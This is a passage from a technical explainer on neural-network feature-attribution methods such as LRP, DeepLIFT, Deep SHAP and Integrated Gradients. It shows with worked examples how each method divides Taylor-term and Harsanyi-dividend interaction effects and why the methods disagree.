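LRP-αβ, a relative of Deep Taylor, assigns α times the unit's score to the positive inputs and β times the score to the negative inputs. Within each group, it divides the amount in proportion to the inputs' contributions. When a unit has inputs of both signs, the division is complete only if α and β add up to one. With α = 2 and β = −1, the first input's score is 4 and the second's is −2. The first input's score includes twice the pair's interaction effect of −1, while the second's includes that effect with the opposite sign, as +1. The second input's score also includes −3 from the first input's independent effect.

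### LRP-ε is Gradient×Input

The ε in LRP-ε is a small number that keeps the denominator away from zero. If we ignore it, input i receives zᵢ/(z₁ + … + zₙ + c) of the unit's score. In a ReLU network this produces the same scores as Gradient×Input, however many layers there are:

1. At the top, the output unit's score is its own value. The gradient of the output with respect to itself is 1, so the score equals value times gradient.
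2. Suppose the same is true of a unit further down, with value y and gradient G, so that its score is yG. If the unit is active, y is the sum of its contributions and its bias. Input i therefore receives zᵢ/y of yG, which is zᵢG, or xᵢ × wᵢG.
3. The product wᵢG is the part of the gradient for xᵢ that runs through this unit. Adding up over all the units that xᵢ feeds gives xᵢ times its full gradient.

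(An inactive unit has a score of zero and a gradient of zero, so it passes nothing on.)

Because of this equivalence, Deng and colleagues give LRP-ε the same entry as Gradient×Input, which is each feature's term of total degree one in the expansion around the input. The warning about Gradient×Input therefore also applies to LRP-ε. In the ReLU unit, the second input's score of −1 is a term of total degree one around the input, but it is entirely an interaction effect around the baseline.

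Sources differ on whether the equivalence holds for networks with biases. Sarpong and Commey state it only for ReLU networks without them, while Deng and colleagues state it for ReLU networks in general. It depends on whether the denominator includes the bias, as in Deng and colleagues, or leaves it out, as in the first formula in Bach and colleagues. If our unit had a bias of 1, its output would be 3. With the bias in the denominator, the scores would still be 3 and −1, as for Gradient×Input, and the remaining 1 would go to the bias. Without it, the scores would be 4.5 and −1.5, which sum to the full output of 3.

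### Why Rescale follows the degrees

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, designed DeepLIFT to explain changes from a baseline. Running the baseline input through the network gives every unit a baseline value. If Δzᵢ is the change in a contribution and Δy the change in the unit's output, the Rescale rule gives input i

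Δzᵢ/(Δz₁ + … + Δzₙ) × Δy

Rescale can pass a score through a unit whose gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that outputs x₁ + x₂, capped at 1. At (1, 1), both the gradients and the leave-one-out scores are zero, but Rescale gives each input 0.5. When the inputs are 0 or 1, the network is a logical OR, with a dividend of 1 for each input and −1 for the pair.

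Rescale also avoids a jump that affects Gradient×Input and LRP-ε. For example, a ReLU unit with a single input and a bias of −10 outputs 1 when the input is 11, and Rescale gives the input 1. Gradient×Input gives the input 11 and assigns −10 to the bias, but it gives the input 0 when the input is just below 10. According to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT gives similar results to LRP when all the baseline values in the network are zero, as in our ReLU unit.

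For a single smooth unit, Rescale gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. The proof by Deng and colleagues uses the fact that the unit depends on its inputs only through their weighted sum. At every point on the straight line from the baseline, the gradient for input i is its weight times g′, the slope of the activation function, which is the same for all inputs. The Integrated Gradients scores are therefore proportional to the Δzᵢ. They also add up to Δy, so they must equal the Rescale scores.

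Since Integrated Gradients divides Taylor terms by degree, Rescale must do so too, even though its formula doesn't contain them. In the earlier example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), Rescale divides the output in the ratio 1 to 3, giving 16 and 48, the same as Integrated Gradients. The two methods match in each feature's total because the expansion of a power of a sum always contains the mixed terms in the amounts needed to produce those totals.

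(If the changes cancel, the Rescale formula becomes 0/0, and Shrikumar and colleagues use the gradient instead. For a logistic unit with contributions of 1 and −1, no bias and a zero baseline, this gives scores of 0.25 and −0.25. The independent effects are only 0.231 and −0.231, and the pair's dividend is zero. The missing 0.019 comes from interaction terms that cancel in the dividend but not in the scores, as in x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂².)

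ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so we can't use the degrees of Taylor terms to explain why Rescale assigns the whole −1 to the second input in our example. We can explain it with the synergy function, which for the pair is max(0, z₁ + z₂) − max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂). It equals z₂ all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, −1). The interaction effect there changes only with the second contribution, so a method that follows the gradient along the line assigns all of it to the second input.

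### Deep Taylor and effects among negative inputs

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced deep Taylor in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They wanted scores that add up to the output and are never negative, which assumes that no input counts as evidence against the prediction. In our example, where the total is 2, the second input therefore can't score −1.

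The rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion of each unit around a root, a nearby point where the unit's output is zero. When the inputs can't be negative, the derivation looks for a root by scaling down the inputs with positive weights and leaving the others unchanged. In our example, reducing the first contribution from 3 to 1 brings the output to 0. The first contribution changes by 2 and the second doesn't change, so the scores are 2 and 0. If there are several positive contributions, they all shrink by the same percentage, so the rule divides the score in proportion to them.

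The 2 is the first input's independent effect when measured from this root. Deng and colleagues instead measure effects from zero, where the first input receives its own independent effect of 3 and all of the pair's interaction effect of −1. Both descriptions are correct, but only the second allows a comparison with methods that use the zero baseline.

(Montavon and colleagues use other rules for the input layer. One of them divides a unit's score in proportion to the squared weights. If the weights in our example are 3 and −1 and both inputs are 1, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2. The nearest root raises the second input slightly, so the second input gets credit for not being higher.)

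Deng and colleagues show that Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ can also credit a positive input with part of an effect it did not contribute to. This happens because the unit's Taylor terms combine into multiples of PᵖNᵠ, where P is the sum of the positive contributions and N is the sum of the negative ones, and the rule multiplies all of these terms by zᵢ/P.

- If p is at least 1, dividing by P cancels one power of P. What remains is a division by degree among the positive inputs in each term.
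- If p is 0, the effect involves negative inputs only. It contains no P to cancel, so the rule simply hands the positive inputs the entire effect, in proportion to their contributions.

For example, with a bias of 2, our ReLU unit outputs 2 at the baseline, 5 with only the first input, 1 with only the second and 4 with both. The dividends are 3 for the first input, −1 for the second and 0 for the pair, so there's no interaction, and the −1 is now the second input's independent effect. Deep Taylor still divides the change of 2 into 2 for the first input and 0 for the second, so the first input's attribution includes an effect that belongs to the second alone.

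The same happens to interactions among negative inputs. Suppose the bias is 2 and the contributions are 4, −1.5 and −1.5. The two negative inputs together can't push the output below 0, so their pair has a dividend of +1. The output rises by 1 from its baseline, and the first input receives all of this increase, which includes the negative inputs' independent effects of −1.5 each and their interaction effect of +1. LRP-αβ also transfers effects in the other direction, from positive inputs to negative ones, which produced the −3 in the earlier example.

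For a ReLU unit with a zero baseline and a bias of zero or less, negative inputs have no effects without a positive input, because the output stays at 0. Montavon and colleagues require biases of zero or less in their theory. With a positive bias, their search may find no root, as in the first of the two examples above. For large image classifiers with positive biases, they treated each bias as an extra input that receives a share of the score. With a bias of 2 and contributions of 3 and −1, the first input then gets 3/5 of the output of 4, or 2.4, and the bias gets 1.6.

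(The theorem concerns the change from the unit's baseline output, whereas LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor divide the unit's whole score. The two are the same when the baseline output is zero. With a bias of 2 and no special treatment of it, Deep Taylor would give the first input all 4, including the 2 that was there from the start.)

### RevealCancel and Deep SHAP

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced RevealCancel because Rescale can give a score of zero to an input that matters. Their example is a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs by computing x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (3, 1), its ReLU unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, as in our example, and the network outputs 3 − 2 = 1. Rescale gives x₁ a score of 3 − 3 = 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for this function.

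RevealCancel treats all the positive changes as one player and all the negative changes as another, and calculates their Shapley values. In our unit:

- The positive group adds 3 if it comes first and 2 − 0 = 2 if it comes second, for an average of 2.5.
- The negative group adds 0 if it comes first and 2 − 3 = −1 if it comes second, for an average of −0.5.

In the network that outputs the smaller input, this makes the scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and 0.5, which are the Shapley values.

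RevealCancel matches the Shapley value here because each group has only one input. But with contributions of 2, 1 and −1 and no bias, RevealCancel gives 1.67, 0.83 and −0.5, while Deep SHAP, which uses the Shapley value of every input separately, gives 1.83, 0.83 and −0.67.

The next table lists the shares of a Taylor term around the baseline for one smooth unit. The term has k inputs and total degree d, of which d₊ comes from positive inputs and d₋ from negative ones.

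| Method | Share of a positive input in the term | Share of a negative input in the term |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | κᵢ/d | κᵢ/d |
| Deep SHAP | 1/k | 1/k |
| RevealCancel | κᵢ/d₊, halved if the term also has negative inputs | κᵢ/d₋, halved if the term also has positive inputs |
| LRP-αβ | α × κᵢ/d₊ | β × κᵢ/d₋ |
| Deep Taylor | κᵢ/d₊ | 0 |

For LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor, one has to add the transfers described above, in which inputs receive effects from terms that don't contain them.

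Shrikumar and colleagues tested the DeepLIFT rules on a task with a built-in interaction. They generated 200-letter DNA sequences and inserted copies of two short patterns, to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences that contained both patterns. Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less when both patterns were present. Using RevealCancel in the layer nearest the output corrected this.

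Using RevealCancel in every layer made the scores noisier, however, and Shrikumar and colleagues preferred Rescale for the lower layers. If a ReLU unit has contributions of 3 and −4 and no bias, its output is 0 and Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0. RevealCancel gives them 1.5 and −1.5, which doesn't help if the unit was only picking up noise. But on handwritten digits, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. The DNA test is useful because the researchers knew which patterns they had inserted, but it doesn't show that either rule is better for networks in general.

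### From one unit to the whole network

The proof for LRP-ε covers the whole network. For the other five methods, Deng and colleagues prove their results for a single layer, treating the unit above as the output and the units below as the features. A way of sharing out effects that holds at each layer doesn't necessarily hold for the whole network.

Take a network with two ReLU units and three features:

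h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = max(0, h + x₃ − 1)

With the input at (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, the output is 1 only if all three features are present. The network is an AND, and its only nonzero dividend is 1, for the set of all three features. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. Integrated Gradients does too, because all three gradients are 0 over the first two thirds of the line from the baseline to the input and 1 over the last third.

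Deep SHAP starts at the top unit, which is an AND of h and x₃, and gives each of them 1/2. The lower unit, h, is an AND of x₁ and x₂, so each of those gets half of h's 1/2. The scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Both divisions are correct Shapley values, but x₃ gets twice as much as x₁ because it enters the network one layer later. Rescale, RevealCancel and Deep Taylor give the same three scores.

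The difference comes from the orders in which the features can arrive. The Shapley value uses all six orders, and each feature is last in two of them. Deep SHAP treats h as a single player, so x₁ and x₂ always arrive together. Of the four orders that keep them together, x₃ is last in two, and x₁ and x₂ are each last in one.

A single unit, max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), computes the same function when the features lie between 0 and 1. With this unit, Deep SHAP and Rescale would give each feature 1/3. Sarpong and Commey use the term implementation invariance for the requirement that models with identical outputs get identical scores, and these layer-by-layer rules violate it. A feature's share of a dividend can therefore depend on how the network is wired as well as on the dividend's feature set.

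Even a single unit can be treated as two layers, the weighted sum and the activation function. The Shapley values for the sum are then the inputs' contributions to it, and the activation function has only one input, which receives all the credit. For our first ReLU unit, this version of Deep SHAP gives 3 and −1, the same as the Rescale scores, instead of 2.5 and −0.5.

Smooth networks have the same problem. Suppose the lower unit squares x₁, and the upper unit adds x₂ and squares the sum, so the output is (x₁² + x₂)². At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 4, and Rescale gives 2 to each feature. The Taylor terms of the whole network are x₁⁴, 2x₁²x₂ and x₂², and splitting each term in proportion to its features' degrees gives 2.33 to x₁ and 1.67 to x₂. Rescale splits the interaction equally because the lower unit's output and x₂ each have degree one in it at the upper unit. But the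 lower unit's output is x₁², so x₁ has degree two in the interaction when the network is taken as a whole.

Rescale multiplies the average slopes of the two layers, which are 1 and 2 for x₁. Integrated Gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and then averages the products. Both slopes rise along the line, so the average of the products is larger than the product of the averages. Sarpong and Commey note that Rescale approaches Integrated Gradients when the changes are small, since the slopes then vary little.

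Deep Taylor has a similar difficulty. Below the top layer, a unit's score depends on its own value and on a factor from the layers above. That factor also depends on the units below, but Montavon and colleagues treat it as constant because they consider this dependence weak.

Deng and colleagues left all six layer-by-layer methods out of their numerical check because, they explain, the formulas for these methods mainly describe how scores pass between layers. The small errors they report for other methods therefore don't show how closely the one-layer shares match the scores that layer-by-layer methods give to the features of a deep network.

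## Tracing a disagreement between two methods to its terms

Suppose two methods score the same prediction of the same model from the same baseline. Both scores are weighted sums of the same Taylor terms, so we can subtract one from the other term by term:

aᵢ − aᵢ′ = Σ over κ of (w(i, κ) − w′(i, κ)) × I(κ)

Here w and w′ are the two methods' shares. A term adds to the disagreement only if the methods give the feature different shares of it. For x₁ in the running example, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients compare as follows:

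| Taylor term | Value | Shapley share | Integrated Gradients share | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2x₂² | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6x₁²x₂ | 6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | −1 |

The whole gap between 7 and 8 for x₁ comes from the term 6x₁²x₂. The gap for x₂ is +1 because both methods divide the full 12, so a method that attributes less to x₁ must attribute that much more to x₂.

A gap between two methods can also come from a term with only one variable. Gradient×Input gives x₂ a score of 10, which is 6 more than Integrated Gradients gives it. Of this 6, 4 comes from the interaction and 2 comes from 2x₂², which Gradient×Input counts twice.

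*GRANITE* proves a version of the formula that uses Harsanyi dividends instead of Taylor terms, for the standalone score, the Shapley value and leave-one-out. All three give each feature its whole independent effect, so subtracting one method's attribution from another's leaves only interaction effects.

Dividends are enough to compare any two masking methods, but comparing a masking method with a gradient method requires Taylor terms. For example, every dividend of x₁²x₂ − x₁x₂² is zero, but its Taylor terms, 1 and −1, give the correct difference between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients for x₁: (1/2 − 2/3) × 1 + (1/2 − 1/3) × (−1) = −1/3.

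### When methods must agree, and when they can reverse an order or a sign

If a model has no interactions, all methods that give each independent effect entirely to its own feature must agree. These include the standalone score, the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients. LIME agrees with them if it uses the same baseline, has no penalty and doesn't select features, because its linear function then fits every masked output exactly. Gradient×Input can differ when the response to a feature is curved. RISE and Occlusion-patch can differ because they give features part of each other's independent effects.

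Two attribution methods can agree even when features interact. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, for example, agree on any model in which features interact only in pairs, however strong those interactions are.

Two methods rank a pair of features in opposite orders when the first feature's attribution minus the second's is positive under one method and negative under the other. In the running example, this difference for x₁ and x₂ is 2 under the Shapley value and 4 under Integrated Gradients. Increasing the coefficient of x₂² by 1 reduces both differences by 1, so the methods rank the features in opposite orders whenever that coefficient is between 4 and 6. This is why changing it to 5 earlier reversed only the Shapley ranking.

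The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, leave-one-out and the standalone score each give every feature in an interaction an equal share of its effect. An interaction that contains both of the features being compared therefore adds the same amount to their scores, so only interactions that contain exactly one of them can change their order. Suppose feature A has an independent effect of 5 and no interactions, while feature B has an independent effect of 3 and an interaction effect of 3 with feature C. The Shapley value gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 4.5, so it ranks A first. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 6, so it ranks B first.

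A sign can flip only if interaction effects outweigh an independent effect of the opposite sign. This happens in the earlier example of "not good", where "good" has an independent effect of 2 and the pair has a dividend of −3. The standalone score of "good" is 2, its Shapley value is 0.5 and its leave-one-out score is −1.

### How far apart two scores can be

We can limit the disagreement between methods without knowing their exact shares. Take the methods in the Harsanyi set, where a feature's share of any interaction effect is always between 0 and 1. Its score is highest if it receives all of the positive interaction effects it takes part in and none of the negative ones, and lowest in the opposite case:

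H({i}) + (the negative interaction effects that involve i) ≤ aᵢ ≤ H({i}) + (the positive interaction effects that involve i)

In the running example, x₁'s score must be between 4 and 10, and x₂'s between 2 and 8. Two methods can disagree about a feature's score by at most the sum of the absolute values of its interaction effects, which is 6 here. The features can't all be at their upper limits at once, because the scores must add up to 12.

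(Leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the standalone score don't divide interactions completely, but their shares are also between 0 and 1, so they stay within the same limits. Integrated Gradients can fall outside them. For that method one has to use the positive and negative Taylor terms instead of the dividends, provided the series converges absolutely.)

Game theorists knew these divisions long before anyone applied them to features. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) credits the Harsanyi set to work by Vasil'ev in 1978 and 1981. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) describes the same set of divisions under the name selectope. A selector picks one member of every coalition to receive that coalition's whole dividend, and the selectope contains all weighted averages of the resulting divisions. In the running example, selectors produce two divisions,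 (10, 2) and (4, 8). The Shapley value is halfway between them, and Integrated Gradients is two-thirds of the way from (4, 8) to (10, 2).

Vasil'ev also proved that when no dividend is negative, the Harsanyi set equals the core, the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could get alone. With negative dividends, the limits can be much looser. For the first sentence of the chain-of-thought prompt, they allow any score from 1.000 − 0.987 − 0.571 = −0.558 to 1.000 + 0.558 = 1.558. A negative score would be strange, since adding this sentence never lowered the model's accuracy.

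*Beyond Shapley Values* describes a narrower family, the Weber set, which excludes such scores. Its methods average a feature's marginal effect over different orders of adding the features, with any probabilities for the orders. In each order, a set's dividend goes to the last of its members to be added, so these methods all belong to the Harsanyi set. But the score they give a feature can't be below its smallest marginal effect or above its largest, which are 0 and 1.000 for the first sentence.

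*Beyond Shapley Values* also argues that how one divides the effects matters less than how one defines the masked outputs. This is reasonable when interaction effects are small. For the prompt, though, the choice of order alone can give the first sentence all or none of the credit.

### How large interaction effects are in fitted models

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured interaction effects in models trained on tabular data, using rows of the training data as baselines. For each feature and each row, Oh ran the model on four inputs:

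- the original input
- the original input with this feature's value taken from the row
- the row with this feature's value taken from the original input
- the row itself

The first two outputs give the feature's leave-one-out score and the other two give its standalone score. Subtracting the standalone score from the leave-one-out score leaves the sum of all the interaction effects that involve the feature.

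The main comparison used six datasets on incomes, bank marketing, diabetes, bike rentals, and house prices in California and in Ames, Iowa. Oh trained six types of model on each: random forests, two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and CatBoost), a simple neural network, a support vector machine, and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. For each of the 36 combinations of dataset and model, Oh explained 10 predictions with 100 baselines. Interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect, with the lowest share for CatBoost on the Ames houses and the highest for TabNet on bank marketing.

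These percentages are probably too high because the calculation lets positive and negative standalone scores cancel, but not interaction effects. It averages the standalone scores over the baselines before taking the absolute value, but takes the absolute value of each interaction effect before averaging. For example, if a feature has standalone scores of 3 and −1 at two baselines and interaction effects of 1 and −3, the formula gives interactions a share of 2/(1 + 2), or 67%, even though both kinds of effect have an average absolute value of 2.

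Even so, the leave-one-out and SHAP rankings tend to differ more where interactions are larger, as the difference formula suggests. Oh also reports how well the two rankings agree for each combination of dataset and model. Over the 36 combinations, the correlation between this agreement and the interaction share works out at about −0.6, though 10 predictions per combination is a small sample.

Interactions can also be concentrated in a few features. In a typical prediction, only 7–17% of features had an active interaction on the income and Ames data, compared with 78–90% on the California houses. The income and Ames data have many yes-or-no columns, most of which have little effect on any one prediction.

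For example, in a case study of medical insurance charges that used a random forest, smoking had an average standalone score of about $18,800 among the smokers Oh analysed. The interaction effect was about +$7,200 for those with a body-mass index of 30 or more and about −$8,800 for the others. Leave-one-out therefore gives smoking a score of about $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second, while the standalone score is roughly the same for both.

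Oh uses these quantities to label how each feature acts in a prediction:

| Label | Standalone and leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Both are close to zero |
| Standalone | They are about equal |
| Amplified | Leave-one-out is larger |
| Redundant | Leave-one-out is smaller, and the other features alone make up at least half of the difference |
| Gated | Leave-one-out is smaller, and the other features don't make up for it |
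| Reversed | They have opposite signs |

Sizes here are absolute values. By default, Oh treats an effect as close to zero if its size is below a tenth of the standard deviation of the model's output over the baselines.

Redundancy and gating can produce interactions of the same size, so the size alone doesn't show which one is present. Suppose two features are each high half of the time. If a model computes a logical OR and both features are high, the first is redundant because the second would be enough. The pair's interaction effect, averaged over the baselines, is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. If the model computes an AND and only the first feature is high, the low second feature blocks the first, and the effect is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25, which is also −0.25.

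Oh tested the labels on simulated data with known rules. They were correct in 86–88% of cases overall, but in only about 75% of the redundant and gated ones. The labeling rules were about as accurate when applied to one set of Shapley interaction values, so the labels don't depend on Oh's way of measuring the effects.

Features with nearly equal SHAP values often had different labels. Oh tested this with random forests on four datasets, using 60 predictions from each, and kept the 812 entries (one feature in one prediction) that had a reliable label other than "inactive". Among these, 3,993 pairs from the same dataset had SHAP values with the same sign and within 10% of each other. The labels differed in 45% of these pairs for insurance, 51% for both wine quality and bike rentals, and 57% for the California houses. Even when both entries were for the same feature, the labels differed in 36%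 of pairs. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 in two of the wines, but its interaction effect was 0.008 in one and 0.078 in the other.

For comparison with these percentages, two entries drawn at random from all four datasets would have different labels at least 55% of the time, since the most common label covered 47% of the entries. Nearly equal SHAP values are therefore little evidence that two features act in the same way. A classifier given only an entry's SHAP value predicted the label correctly 37% of the time, which is worse than always choosing the most common label. Accuracy rose to 76% when the SHAP value was split into its independent and interaction parts.

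### Explaining one region at a time

If interactions cause the disagreement, one remedy is to compare each input only with baselines for which the interactions are weak. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, use the example of a model that outputs x₀ if x₁ is at least 0, and x₂ otherwise. Here are the scores at (x₀, x₁, x₂) = (0.8, 0.5, 0.4), where the output is 0.8, for two baselines:

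| Method | Baseline (0, −0.5, 0) | Baseline (0, 0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| Shapley value | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| Leave-one-out | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

With the first baseline, masking x₁ makes the model switch from x₀ to x₂, which creates interactions. The second baseline is on the same side of the switch as the input, so there are no interactions and the methods agree.

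Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree called an FD-Tree. Each split uses the feature and threshold that bring the model closest to a sum of single-feature functions within the resulting regions. Each explanation then uses only baselines from the input's own region. In the example, the tree split the data at x₁ = 0.02, almost exactly where the model switches. The method also increased agreement for random forests and boosted trees on six real datasets.

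This agreement removes information from the scores. In the example, x₁ scores zero in both regions, although it decides which of the other features the model uses. That information is now in the tree, so users need to see the tree as well as the scores, as Laberge and colleagues recommend.

*GRANITE* (2026) extends the approach with a tree that can minimise the gap between any two chosen methods, including gaps caused by different ways of masking correlated features. One of its examples contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Over the whole dataset, the standalone score of x₁ averages to zero, while its leave-one-out score is 3x₁x₂. After a split on x₂, both methods give 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other.

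In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue that when a model switches between features, any feature it doesn't use in the input's region should score zero. They would therefore count the Shapley value's 0.2 for x₂ as an error. But the 0.2 correctly reflects the comparison with the baseline, since the model uses x₂ once x₁ is masked. Their objection is better understood as a reason to choose another baseline.

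Their own method, R-LOCO, trains a new model without each feature and records how much worse the prediction for each data point becomes. It then groups points with similar losses, rather than looking for weak interactions. Each point's scores are its group's average losses. These scores measure how useful a feature is for predicting the outcome, rather than how one fixed model uses it.

### When the models differ instead of the methods

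Two models that make the same decision can also have different explanations under the same method. Here the effects differ but the shares are the same, so the difference formula doesn't apply. For a linear method such as the Shapley value, the gap between the scores for models f and g is the score for the function f − g.

To study this kind of disagreement, Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and compared their SHAP feature rankings on inputs that all five models put in the same class. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For some defendants in the COMPAS data whom XGBoost and the logistic regression both classed as high-risk,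 SHAP ranked prior convictions first for XGBoost and age first for the logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between 0.68 and 0.42 to interactions in the process that generated the data. Trees can represent these interactions, but a linear model can't. The paper's theorem states that for two types of model that can represent different functions, the gap disappears if and only if the data contain no interactions.

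Interactions can contribute to disagreement between models, but they aren't necessary for it, because a linear model can't represent curves either. Suppose the true log-odds of an outcome are x₁² + x₂ − 1/3, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. This formula has no interaction between the features. With enough data, a tree-based model learns the curve, but a logistic regression gives x₁ a weight of about zero, since positive and negative values of x₁ have the same effect. At (1, 0.5), both models predict the outcome. If we explain the log-odds relative to their average, the tree-based model gives x₁ about 0.67 and x₂ 0.5, while the logistic regression gives x₁ about zero and x₂ all the credit.

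The proof also assumes that two tree-based models are identical if they always predict the same class. But models can predict the same class for every input and still give different probabilities, which is enough to change their SHAP values.

The experiments don't establish the cause. Agreement was lower on datasets with more features, but more features don't necessarily mean stronger interactions. In a controlled test on identical training data, two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. However, XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. Neural networks provide a better check because their training depends on the seed. Pairs of neural networks fell below the 0.5 threshold in 34.4% of comparisons, against 10.0% for pairs of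 tree-based models, and Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem doesn't explain this.

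## How the effects change with the baseline and the building blocks

The effects that methods divide are not fixed properties of a prediction. They depend on the baseline, as the running example, 4x₁ + 2x₂² + 6x₁²x₂ at (1, 1), shows:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | H({1}) | H({2}) | H({1,2}) | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | (7, 5) | (8, 4) |
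| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 8 | −4 | 26 | −18 | (−13, 17) | (−12, 16) |

With a baseline of (1, 0), masking x₁ changes nothing because its baseline value equals its actual value. The interaction effect is therefore zero, and x₂ has an independent effect of 8. Any method that divides each effect completely among the features involved in it must give (0, 8), so the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients now give the same attributions.

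For a baseline of (b₁, b₂), the pair's dividend is 6(1 − b₁²)(1 − b₂). This can take any value, and its sign changes in the last row.

The first row explains why the output is 12 rather than 0, and the second explains why it is 12 rather than 4. The model does not determine which comparison is right. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a checklist of the choices that studies should report with their scores.

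### Averaging over the data

One can also fill in the masked features with values from the data and average the outputs, instead of picking one baseline. A marginal average uses every example in the data, while a conditional average uses only examples that match the input on the features still present. To mask the income of a 60-year-old loan applicant, the marginal version draws incomes from all applicants, and the conditional version draws them only from 60-year-olds.

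Marginal dividends are the averages of the dividends for the individual baselines, so the shares derived earlier still apply. But averaging the dividends over baselines differs from computing them at the average baseline. Suppose the two features in the running example are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average baseline is (0, 0), which gives Shapley values of (7, 5). The marginal interaction effect is 6(x₁² − 1)x₂, because x₁² averages 1. This effect is zero at the input, and the marginal Shapley values are (4, 6), which reverses the ranking of the features.

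Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that the average baseline and the marginal average give the same effects if the model is linear, or if the features are independent and no feature is raised to a power above one.

Conditional averages behave differently when features are correlated. Take the model 4x₁, which ignores x₂, and let both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. At (1, 1) the output is 4. Someone who knows only that x₂ is 1 would expect x₁ to be 0.5 and the output to be 2, so the conditional masked output for x₂ alone is 2. The scores are:

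| How features are removed | Standalone | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline of (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Marginal average | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Conditional average | (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |

Only the conditional version credits x₂. It also produces an interaction effect of 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 in a model that has no interactions. This effect comes from the data, where x₂ repeats part of the information in x₁.

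Fumagalli and colleagues show the same thing with four correlated features, one of which had no effect on the target. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional standalone scores of all four features were equally high. The leave-one-out scores were small because the remaining features could substitute for any missing one.

Whether the 2 is a mistake depends on the question. If an auditor wants to check whether a loan model uses an applicant's age, a score that comes only from age's correlation with income would mislead them. The same score is correct if they want to know how much knowing the applicant's age helps predict the model's decision.

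The marginal version runs the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, and the model's outputs there may be meaningless. The conditional version avoids these combinations but requires estimating a separate distribution for every set of present features.

### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians have long used a similar decomposition called functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA. It writes a model as a sum of functions, one for each set of features:

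f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The component for a set is the average output with that set's features held fixed, minus the components of all its smaller subsets. This is the recursive formula for dividends, applied to functions instead of numbers. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that each component's value at the input equals the set's dividend for all three ways of removing features. With a single baseline, the components are the synergy functions described earlier.

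The name comes from the marginal version, whose components are uncorrelated when the features are independent, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, each of the five terms has a variance of 1, so the output has a variance of 5. When the features are correlated, the variances no longer add up this way.

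Fumagalli and colleagues classify attribution methods by two choices, which are the rows and columns of the table above. The row determines the effects, and the column determines how much of each interaction effect a score includes. They call the columns pure, partial and full. Several methods called SHAP are in the same column but different rows, so two programs that both compute exact Shapley values can still disagree.

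Moving between columns can matter just as much. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The standalone score of "but" was negative, while its Shapley value and leave-one-out score were positive. The word had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

The grid doesn't cover every method. Fumagalli and colleagues note that LIME doesn't fully fit it, and that some gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients, divide pieces smaller than a component.

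### Learning a baseline from the model

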